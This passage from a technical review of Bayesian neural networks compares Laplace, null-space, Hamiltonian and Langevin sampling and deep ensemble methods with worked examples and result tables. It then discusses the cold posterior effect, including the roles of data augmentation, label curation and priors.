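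Roy and colleagues trace the underfitting to these equivalent weights. When a network has many more weights than data points, the weights can move in many directions without changing the training predictions to first order. The Laplace Gaussian is as wide as the prior in all these directions. Moving along them leaves the tangent model's training predictions unchanged, but the actual network's equivalent weights lie on curves (uv = 0.95 is a hyperbola), and a Gaussian that spreads along straight lines soon leaves them. To test this, they gave a network of fixed size more training data, which reduces the number of such directions. The underfitting became milder, as their explanation predicts.

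To fix this, they replace the single Gaussian draw with a random walk. Each small step uses the curvature at the current weights rather than at the starting point, so the walk can follow the curves. The version they tested, Laplace diffusion, steps only in directions that change the training predictions. They compared it with the two older methods, using the same prior for all three. The Brier score in the table sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

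| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 0.022 | 0.137 |
| MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 0.117 | 0.251 |
| MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 14.6% | 1.176 | 0.443 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 90.6% | 0.141 | 0.108 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 86.2% | 0.207 | 0.147 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 9.8% | 1.295 | 0.518 |
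| CIFAR-10 | Laplace diffusion | 90.5% | 0.155 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised Laplace | 86.3% | 0.222 | 0.337 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled Laplace | 71.7% | 0.422 | 0.221 |

Sampled Laplace does little better than guessing on the first two data sets, which have ten classes each. It looks less bad on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a much tighter prior there to get meaningful samples. They note that such a prior also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing.

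The accuracies and Brier scores support the diffusion method, but the reported calibration errors are hard to rely on. ECE, as usually defined, cannot exceed the error rate plus the difference between 100% and the mean confidence. For Laplace diffusion on MNIST, with a mean confidence of 98.8%, that limit is 0.025, but the reported value is 0.137. The values for linearised Laplace on MNIST and for both methods on CIFAR-10 also exceed their limits. The reported negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on Fashion-MNIST is impossible too, since a classifier that gets 9.4% of the images wrong must score at least 0.065. The claim that diffusion has the best calibration is therefore weakly supported, and on CIFAR-10 even the reported numbers favour sampled Laplace.

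The method also takes more computation, since every step needs the curvature at new weights. Diagonal and layer-by-layer matrices would take less, but it is unclear whether they could help, because they break the invariance the method relies on.

### Varying only what the data leave open

Roy and colleagues also considered the opposite random walk, which moves only along weights that leave every training prediction unchanged. Its predictions have no variance on the training data, but they vary at a new input if some of those weights give different predictions there. Miani, Roy and Hauberg turned the idea into a practical method in *Bayes without Underfitting* (2025), using the tangent model. Their Gaussian has the prior's variance in the directions that preserve the training predictions (the null space of J) and zero variance in all others.

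Suppose a straight line y = a + bx is fitted to one training point, (1, 1), with prior variances of 1 for a and b. The null space contains the changes to a and b that are equal and opposite, so the sampled lines all pass through the training point. The variance of their predictions at x is (1 − x)²/2, which is 0 at x = 1 and 40.5 at x = 10.

This is the exact posterior of the tangent model if the trained network fits its data perfectly and the data contain no noise. In the two-weight network, where the data are noisy, all weights that preserve the training predictions produce the same slope, so the method would give zero epistemic uncertainty at every input. The exact posterior has some, because two noisy points don't determine the slope exactly.

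Computing the null space directly would require inverting a matrix with one row per training output, which is 600,000 rows for MNIST's 60,000 training images and ten classes. The 2025 method instead works through the data in batches. It draws a random vector from the prior, removes the part that would change the predictions on the first batch, does the same for each remaining batch, and then repeats the cycle. The vector converges to one that changes no training prediction. For networks with far more weights than training outputs, each cycle takes about as much compute as an epoch of training.

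Roy compared this posterior with several baselines on familiar test data. One baseline, SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging Gaussian, 2019), needs no curvature matrix. It keeps running SGD after the network has reached a good solution, records the weights, and fits a Gaussian to them. The table gives the NLL on test images. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
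|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trained network | 0.080 | 0.325 | 0.188 | 0.422 |
| Null-space posterior | 0.080 | 0.325 | 0.188 | 0.422 |
| SWAG | 0.064 | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.445 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.090 | 0.339 | 0.197 | 0.406 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.129 | 0.922 | 0.187 | 0.465 |

The null-space posterior matches the plain network to three decimals on every data set, with identical accuracies. It avoids underfitting but doesn't improve calibration on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10 the plain network had a mean confidence of 95.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%, and the null-space posterior changed neither figure. The ECE values from this comparison are unusable for the same reason as before, since one is 0.787 for a network whose accuracy and confidence allow at most 0.042. Because the method holds the training predictions fixed, any benefit has to appear on inputs further from the training data.

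A variant for networks with many outputs needs less computation because it preserves only the loss on each training example instead of every output. This lets the weights vary in more directions, and on CIFAR-10 the variant cut accuracy to 85.5% and raised the NLL to 2.643.

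## Sampling the posterior and training ensembles

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws weight settings from the posterior itself, so a region with twice the posterior probability gets twice as many draws. It produces these settings in a chain, randomly changing each one to get the next.

The usual way to get the proportions right is the Metropolis rule. The sampler proposes a change, with proposals equally likely in either direction. If the new setting has a higher posterior density, the chain moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old one. Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The chain always accepts a proposed move from the second to the first, but accepts one from the first to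 the second only two thirds of the time. The moves in the two directions balance when 60% of the draws are the first setting, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The sampler doesn't have to compute the evidence p(D), because it cancels in the ratio of densities.

In a large network, almost any sizeable random change to the weights makes the fit worse, so a simple Markov chain hardly moves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to find better proposals. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, points out that these proposals can be far from the current weights and still be accepted with high probability.

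### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The method treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), so low ground has high posterior density. One update goes like this:

1. Draw a random momentum r, with one standard Gaussian number per weight.
2. Subtract ε/2 times the gradient of U from r (a half-kick).
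3. Add εr to the weights (a drift).
4. Compute the gradient at the new weights and apply another half-kick.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which together make one leapfrog step, L times.
6. Compare the total energy H = U(w) + |r|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability exp(H_start − H_end), or with certainty if the energy fell. After a rejection, count the old weights as a draw again.

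The textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that exact motion would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The accept step corrects for the error from moving in finite steps. According to *LazyHMC* (2026), the symmetric order of kick, drift and kick makes the path reversible, so reversing the momentum and repeating the same steps leads back to the start.

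In the one-weight model with data (1, 1) and (2, 2), the gradient of U is 21w − 20. Suppose the particle starts at w = 1 with momentum 1, and the step size ε is 0.1. One leapfrog step takes it to w = 1.095 with momentum 0.80. The energy rises from 0.524 to 0.534, so the sampler accepts the move with 99% probability. With ε = 0.4, one step reaches w = 1.32, but the acceptance probability drops to 31%. If ε is above about 0.44, the error grows with every further step.

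The number of steps L sets how far the particle travels. The chain stays near its starting point if L is too small, but the particle turns back if L is too large. In this example, 14 steps of 0.1 return it almost to where it began. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used variant, sets L automatically by stopping when the path starts to double back.

Large models need smaller steps because the energy errors of all the weights add up. With three steps of 0.1, the sampler accepts about 98% of proposals for the one-weight model. If each proposal moved 10,000 independent copies of the model together, the sampler would accept less than 1%. Steps of 0.04 would raise the acceptance rate to about two thirds, but covering the same distance would take eight steps instead of three.

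Each of those steps also needs the whole training set, because the gradient of U is a sum over all training examples. The accept step needs it too, to compute the change in U. With 25 leapfrog steps, one proposal on MNIST's 60,000 images takes 1.5 million gradient computations, the same number as 25 epochs of ordinary training, and produces at most one draw. Izmailov and colleagues nevertheless ran the method on deep networks in 2021 to see what a nearly exact posterior predicts.

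Even with this much computation, the chain may not move from one solution to another. In the two-weight network y = uvx, a particle at one peak of the posterior needs a kinetic energy above 9 to reach the other peak, and a newly drawn momentum provides that much only about once in 8,300 draws. Missing the other peak does no harm in this network because both peaks give the same predictions, but in a deep network the chain can miss solutions that give different ones.

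### Langevin dynamics on minibatches

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, removes the need for the whole training set. Its update rule, which Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give in a more general form, is

w ← w − ε∇Ũ(w) + √(2ε) ξ

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. Ũ is an estimate of U from a minibatch B, in which the log likelihood of the batch is multiplied by |D|/|B| to stand in for the full sum. Without the last term, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a weight penalty. It is also Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a single leapfrog step of size √(2ε), minibatch gradients and no accept step.

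The draws follow the posterior because of the size of the added noise. In the one-weight model, each step closes a fraction 21ε of the gap to the posterior mean. This reduces the variance of the draws by a fraction of about 42ε, and the noise adds 2ε to it. The two effects balance when the variance is 2ε/42ε = 1/21, the exact posterior variance.

That balance is only approximate, because without an accept step nothing corrects for the finite step size. With full gradients, the variance in this example is 12% too large at ε = 0.01 and 1% too large at ε = 0.001.

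Minibatches also add noise. Suppose the one-weight model has 10,000 observations at x = 1 and uses a step size that alone causes a 1% error. With batches of 100, the noise from the choice of batch has about the same variance as the deliberately added noise, so the draws have about twice the correct variance. A step 100 times smaller would reduce this excess to 1%, but the sampler would need 100 times as many steps to explore the same range, which would cancel the computation saved by using minibatches. In practice, users accept some bias in exchange for speed.

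Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses momentum to move more efficiently and friction to remove the energy added by gradient noise. Some researchers keep the accept-reject step and save computation elsewhere. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a network with two hidden layers of 50 units in the ordinary way, then sample only 13 or 46 of its roughly 2,700 weights.

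Another weakness of minibatch samplers is that successive draws tend to be similar. Kim and colleagues try to make the draws more diverse by writing each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during sampling. They multiply these together afterwards, so prediction takes no extra compute. They acknowledge that when training time is no concern, deep ensembles usually beat minibatch samplers in both accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

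### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. If two networks output probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 that the skin lesion is malignant, the ensemble's probability is 0.775. In regression, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance, and the average is a mixture of the networks' Gaussians.

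Averaging the members' predictions never gives a worse NLL than the members' average NLL. If the lesion is malignant, for example, the ensemble's NLL is 0.255, while the two members' NLLs average 0.281. Averaging can worsen calibration, however. The ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the average of its members' mean confidences, but its accuracy is often higher than theirs, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. This would explain why combining five IVON runs worsened the ECE in the comparison by Shen and colleagues.

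Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. Kim and colleagues call it "technically not a principled Bayesian method", though they add that it partially approximates the posterior. The one-weight model supports their objection. Every training run with a weight penalty ends at w = 20/21, so the members agree everywhere and the ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty. Far from the data, its intervals are as overconfident as those of a single fixed weight.

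An ensemble can also give solutions the wrong weights, because the share of members at each solution depends on how often random starts lead there, which need not match its posterior probability. Suppose two solutions have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their predicted probabilities for the lesion are 0.99 and 0.30. The posterior predictive probability is about 0.71. If 90% of training runs ended at the second solution, a large ensemble would predict about 0.37.

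The argument for ensembles is that they can approximate the posterior predictive well without representing the posterior over weights. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who develop samplers and argue for sampling in *Position*, consider ensembles a valid posterior approximation only in special cases, but they describe the average of an ensemble's diverse solutions as a powerful approximation to Bayesian averaging. The variance of a prediction under the posterior is the variance between solutions plus the average variance within each one. Suppose two equally probable solutions give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 for the lesion, and predictions vary around each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between them is then 0.031 and the variance within them is 0.0025, so the ensemble captures 92% of the total and a chain that stays at one solution captures the other 8%.

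A small change to training makes an ensemble exactly Bayesian in the one-weight model. Each member gets its own w₀, drawn from the prior, and the penalty pulls its weight towards w₀ instead of zero. Each member also gets its own copy of the training answers, with fresh noise e₁ and e₂ of variance 0.25 added. Training then ends at

w = (20 + w₀ + 4e₁ + 8e₂)/21

The mean is 20/21 and the variance is (1 + 4 + 16)/441 = 1/21, so every member is an independent draw from the posterior. The same argument works for any linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, but not for deep networks in general.

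I think the dispute is mostly about what "Bayesian" should mean. The one-weight model is enough to show that an ordinary deep ensemble is not a sample from the posterior. In a deep network, how closely the ensemble's average prediction matches the posterior predictive depends on how much of the variance lies between solutions, which experiments have to measure.

### Chains that start from an ensemble

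An ensemble reaches several solutions but doesn't explore around them, whereas a sampling chain explores around only one. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by training several networks, usually 12, and then starting a chain from each.

Their sampler moves the weights at a constant speed, and only the direction of travel changes:

dw = u dt

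du = (I − uuᵀ)[∇log p(w | D)/(d − 1) dt + η dW]

Here u is a unit vector giving the direction of motion, d is the number of weights, and dW is random noise. The gradient turns u towards higher posterior density, and the noise, with strength η, keeps the path from repeating itself. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any change along u, which would alter the speed. In the limit of small steps, the draws follow the posterior for any value of η.

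The sampler has no accept-reject test, so its finite steps introduce bias. Sommer and colleagues argue that keeping the test would require ever smaller steps as networks grow, while without it a slightly smaller step makes the bias negligible compared with the errors from bad starting points and too few draws. The exact motion conserves energy, so they use variation in energy to gauge the error. They adjust the step size to keep that variation near a target, which they gradually lower while the chain settles. They run each chain for 50,000 steps of settling and tuning, then for 10,000 more, of which they keep every tenth.

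They compared it with an earlier method that runs the No-U-Turn Sampler from the same kind of starting points. The test used six regression data sets and networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The calibration error below is the root mean square gap between stated and actual coverage for 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals. Sampling times exclude ensemble training.

| Data set | Minutes, No-U-Turn | Minutes, microcanonical | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Calibration error, No-U-Turn | Calibration error, microcanonical |
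|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 48.3 | 5.4 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | 152.9 | 19.5 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

The speed-up is eight- to ninefold on the two largest data sets, under threefold on the others, and absent on the smallest. Much of it comes from the microcanonical chains' fixed budget of 120,000 gradient evaluations. On larger problems, the No-U-Turn chains repeatedly reached their cap of 1,024 evaluations per draw, or about 1.1 million in total.

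The calibration results are less clear. Sampling was much better calibrated than the ensemble on energy, yacht and bike sharing, but the ensemble was marginally better calibrated than the microcanonical chains on the other three data sets. The yacht data also has only about 62 test points per split. The microcanonical chains had the best NLL on all six data sets. On protein, for example, they scored 0.750, against 0.760 for No-U-Turn and 1.024 for the ensemble. Part of the improvement comes from a better fit rather than better uncertainty estimates, since the typical prediction error on the energy data fell from 0.120 for the ensemble to 0.034.

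The chains had not converged by the usual standards. A common diagnostic that compares different parts of a chain stayed notably above the conventional limits of 1.01 and 1.1. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcuts bias the draws. But sampling without such shortcuts can be much slower. On Fashion-MNIST, with a network of 61,706 weights, their method reached 92.5% accuracy in 81 minutes. A version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that keeps the accept step, run with settings from its original paper, reached 81.8% after 15.5 hours.

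### The minibatch version

Those chains still used the whole training set at every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and dropped the added noise, because minibatch gradients are already noisy. They proved that the sampler still targets the posterior in the limit of small steps if the minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions. In real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which makes the draws drift away from the posterior.

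Their remedy rescales each weight by a running estimate of how noisy its gradient is. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian, with gradient noise that varied in strength between coordinates, this cut a measure of bias from 0.245 to 0.038, while stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics scored 0.184. With full gradients, which don't have this noise, the bias was 0.0001. The rescaling treats weights one at a time, so it can't fully correct for noise correlated between them.

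In larger networks, a step that was slightly too large could send a chain into regions of extremely low likelihood. The sampler now undoes any step whose energy error is in roughly the worst 2% of recent errors. Without this safeguard, a network with 11.2 million weights dropped to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The rule prevents such failures but, unlike the accept step it resembles, does not make the draws follow the posterior.

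Besides that network, the largest models were a small language model with 10.8 million weights and an image transformer with 22 million. The table compares methods on the two image models. Cyclical Langevin is a version of Langevin sampling that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to visit more solutions. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette NLL |
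|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | 0.303 | 76.88% | 0.986 |
| Cyclical Langevin | 91.40% | 0.258 | 76.38% | 0.782 |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian | 91.04% | 0.291 | 75.78% | 0.784 |
| Minibatch microcanonical | 91.35% | 0.260 | 77.32% | 0.771 |

All three samplers beat the ensemble on NLL, but the new microcanonical sampler is not clearly better than the older two. Cyclical Langevin matches it on CIFAR-10, and its lead on Imagenette depends on the step size. A step of 0.15 gave an NLL of 0.771, but 0.10 gave 0.893 and 0.20 gave 1.059, which is worse than the ensemble. On the language model, the microcanonical sampler was less sensitive to step size. The stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian sampler had a slightly better best perplexity, 4.26 against 4.30, but a step ten times larger raised its perplexity to 10.9 and the microcanonical sampler's to only 4.45.

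On CIFAR-10, a single trained network had an NLL of 0.439. Exploring around one solution with a single microcanonical chain lowered it to 0.355, and averaging across solutions with an ensemble of eight networks lowered it more, to 0.303. Eight chains, which combine the two methods, reached 0.260. On Fashion-MNIST in the 2025 experiments, the two methods helped about equally, with an NLL of 0.225 for one chain and 0.227 for an ensemble.

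These baselines were fairly weak. The single network had an accuracy of 85.4%. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, which used a different training setup, plain SGD reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than any sampler in the table. IVON had an NLL of 0.219 in that comparison and 1.62 here. The gains over deep ensembles may therefore be smaller when the networks are better trained.

Sampling is no longer the main computational burden. For the CIFAR-10 network it took about 10% longer than the initial training, and for the language model about 2.6 times as long. Prediction is more demanding because the eight chains produce 800 settings of the weights, and each needs its own pass through the network. Storing them takes about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sommer and Rügamer say that prediction with modern sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single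 network, and they want researchers to work on compressing the draws into a smaller set. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size with a realistic amount of computation.

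## What a near-exact posterior predicts

A Bayesian neural network can give bad probabilities because the method approximates the posterior poorly, or because the prior or the likelihood is wrong and the posterior itself predicts poorly. In the one-weight model with a prior variance of 0.01, the posterior was exact, but its 95% interval at x = 10 still missed the line the data lay on. In a deep network the two causes are hard to tell apart, because the exact posterior is normally not available for comparison.

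### Sixty million epochs of sampling

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came close to the exact posterior by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Their main model was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, which leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate.

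When the target distribution is Gaussian, the sampler's particle oscillates, and after a quarter of a cycle its position no longer depends on where it started. If the distribution has standard deviation α, a quarter cycle takes πα/2 units of simulated time. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's standard deviation, √(1/5), for α, assuming that the posterior is about as wide as the prior. The draws later confirmed this for most weights. With a step size of 0.00001, each draw needed 70,248 leapfrog steps and took about an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

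Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variance of the pooled draws with the average variance within a chain and is close to 1 if all chains cover the same region. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% of those from a text network that classified IMDB film reviews. R-hat was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not converged in weight space. They write that they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, which is slightly generous given that R-hat was 1.1 or higher for 9% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10.

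### Good calibration without a good approximation

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples had better accuracy and NLL than a single network, a deep ensemble, Langevin sampling and mean-field variational inference. They were also usually the best on small regression data sets. The single network had the worst ECE, but the other methods had about the same ECE as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples.

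The next table shows how closely each method reproduced the Hamiltonian predictions on CIFAR-10. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, if two methods give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 that a lesion is malignant rather than benign, the total variation between them is 0.35. The first row compares one Hamiltonian chain with the other two.

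| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as reference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian, cyclical steps | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |

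Two samples from the same posterior disagree about the top label on 6% of images, so the reference is not exact. The cyclical sampler comes close to that level of agreement. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles beat Langevin sampling on total variation here, but their figures slightly favor Langevin sampling, at 0.110 compared with 0.115 for ensembles (lower is better). The ensemble is clearly closer to the reference than the variational fit, although only the variational fit is conventionally Bayesian.

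The deep ensemble and the variational fit were also the best calibrated methods on CIFAR-10. The Hamiltonian draws and the Langevin samplers were underconfident, with accuracy that exceeded their confidence. The variational fit was therefore better calibrated than the posterior it approximates. Since a closer approximation would have made its calibration worse, a low ECE is not evidence of an accurate posterior.

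Single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws were often badly overconfident. On some images, the probability a chain gave the true label alternated between nearly 1 and nearly 0. If seven draws in ten give 0.99 and the other three give 0.01, averaging them gives a more sensible probability of 0.70.

The single network in this comparison was weak, partly because Izmailov and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. An ordinary ResNet-20 trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images reaches about 92% accuracy, more than any method in the table. The experiment is evidence that Bayesian averaging beats a single network when both are trained on the same data without augmentation, but it did not test how they compare when both use augmentation.

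### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the posterior predicts badly. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

where U(w) is minus the log likelihood minus the log prior, and T is the posterior temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller T gives a sharper, "cold" one. In the one-weight model the mean stays at 20/21 and the variance becomes T/21. This is the same posterior one would get from 1/T copies of the data and a prior variance multiplied by T. As T approaches zero, all draws end up at the peak, where ordinary training with a weight penalty would also end. (Temperature scaling is a different operation, which divides a trained network's output scores and leaves the weights alone.)

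At T = 1, Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20 did worse on CIFAR-10 than a single network trained with SGD. Below T = 0.1 its accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE all improved, and even at T = 0.0001 averaging predictions over the posterior draws beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment, and one of them used a temperature of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1, and they asked why researchers should seek more accurate approximations if the exact posterior predicts poorly.

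They first suspected their sampler, a minibatch method without an accept-reject step. To test it, they generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that a temperature of T = 1 had to be optimal on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best at T = 1. On the real data, T < 1 was still best for every batch size they tried. These checks are useful, but the small networks had only ten units per layer. Izmailov and colleagues object that finite steps and minibatch noise both spread the draws too widely, which a lower temperature would partly correct.

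This kind of repair does happen with variational fits. Odgers and colleagues showed that cooling a mean-field fit in linear regression multiplies all its variances by T and leaves the mean unchanged, so for any given input, some temperature gives the exact predictive variance. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, T = 0.53 corrects the variance of their difference but makes the fit even more overconfident about their sum. If a cold temperature helps a variational method, that is therefore not evidence against the posterior.

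### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation layer.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
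| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of the normalisation used. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tried six temperatures between 0.001 and 1 with the same sampler. Without augmentation, T = 1 (no cooling) was close to the best on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Sampler errors alone therefore cannot explain why cooling helped only with augmentation.

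A plausible reason for the effect is that an augmented run trains on many versions of each photograph, but the likelihood counts the photograph only once. A mirrored copy adds some information, though less than a new photograph would, so each photograph should count more than once. A temperature below 1 raises the count. Izmailov and colleagues consider cooling reasonable here. Noci and colleagues point out that the prior could instead include the belief that mirroring leaves the label unchanged, and they call the proper treatment an open problem.

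Augmentation can't be the whole explanation for the cold posterior effect, because Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect on film reviews, where they used no augmentation. But that counterexample is fairly weak. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures they tried, and only ECE was slightly better at colder ones. They also ran the original code with its default settings at T = 1 and got 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35, compared with 81% and 0.45 in the original paper. Noci and colleagues supplied a better counterexample by training on small random subsets of SVHN without augmentation. They found the effect again, and it was stronger for smaller subsets.

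### Curated labels and overstated noise

Aitchison proposed another explanation in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020). The makers of standard image collections leave out ambiguous pictures. In his simplified model, S people label each picture independently, and it enters the data set only if they all agree. Suppose each of three labellers calls a picture a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. All three say "cat" with probability 0.729 and "dog" with probability 0.001, so if the picture is included, its label is "cat" 99.9% of the time. The probability that all S labellers choose label y is p(y | x, w) to the power S, which multiplies the log likelihood by S, as a likelihood temperature of 1/S would.

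The experiments by Noci and colleagues count against curation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, but neither showed the effect without data augmentation. The curation theory also predicts the same best temperature for every random subset of a data set, but the effect grew as the subsets shrank. In a simulation with copies of a neural network as labellers, curation produced the effect only when the test images were curated as well as the training images. So curation can cause cold posteriors, but it probably doesn't explain the original finding. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also attributes only part of the effect to curation.

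Curation is a special case of a broader problem, in which the likelihood overstates the label noise. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that overstated noise can produce a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. The one-weight model also reproduces the effect. If the true noise variance is 0.025 but the model assumes 0.25, the predictive variance at x = 10 is 5.01, compared with 0.52 under the correct noise variance. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 reduces it to 0.73. The inference is exact in both cases, so no sampler error is involved. Correcting the noise in the likelihood is a better remedy than cooling because it also corrects the mean.

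Correcting the noise model helps less for classifiers. The preprint of *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews 2022 experiments in which a better model of label noise removed only part of the effect.

### Underfitting

The doctoral thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. A rough calculation suggests how large this underfitting could be. In a Gaussian posterior at temperature T, each direction that the data determine well raises the total training loss of a typical draw by about T/2 above its value at the posterior's peak. With 10,000 such directions and 50,000 images, the excess loss per image is about 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 0.1. Averaging many draws recovers some of the lost accuracy, and the Hamiltonian results on CIFAR-10 suggest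 it can recover a lot.

Cooling doesn't fix every kind of underfitting. In the one-weight model with a prior variance of 0.01, the posterior mean is 1/6, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1. Cooling the whole posterior leaves the mean at 1/6 and narrows the distribution around it. Tempering only the likelihood, with T = 0.1, would move the mean to 2/3. Papers often treat the two operations as equivalent, which is correct for a Gaussian prior if the user also searches over prior variances.

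The thesis also claims that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected a similar claim, in which only the likelihood changes. Changing the likelihood is enough for regression with Gaussian noise, since raising it to the power 1/T multiplies the noise variance by T. It isn't enough for classification, because the class probabilities raised to that power no longer add up to 1, and their sum depends on the weights. If T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by the sum turns these numbers back into probabilities. The sum can then go into the prior, but that prior depends on the training inputs and favours weights that make confident predictions on them. Whether this still counts as a prior is partly a matter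 of definition, but cooling a classifier does amount to assuming that the training labels are clearer than the original model allowed.

### What a Gaussian prior says about functions

A Gaussian prior on weights looks vague but can imply definite beliefs about the network's output. In the two-weight network y = uvx, with standard Gaussian priors on u and v, the slope has a prior variance of 1, as in the one-weight model. But the probability that the slope is within 0.1 of zero is 22% instead of 8%, and the probability that it is above 3 or below -3 is 2% instead of 0.3%.

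Wenzel and colleagues examined the same question in their ResNet-20 by drawing weights from a standard Gaussian and running the network on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Those classes varied between draws, so the predictions averaged over 100 draws were close to uniform. The prior thus amounts to a belief that almost all images belong to the same few classes, with little preference for which ones.

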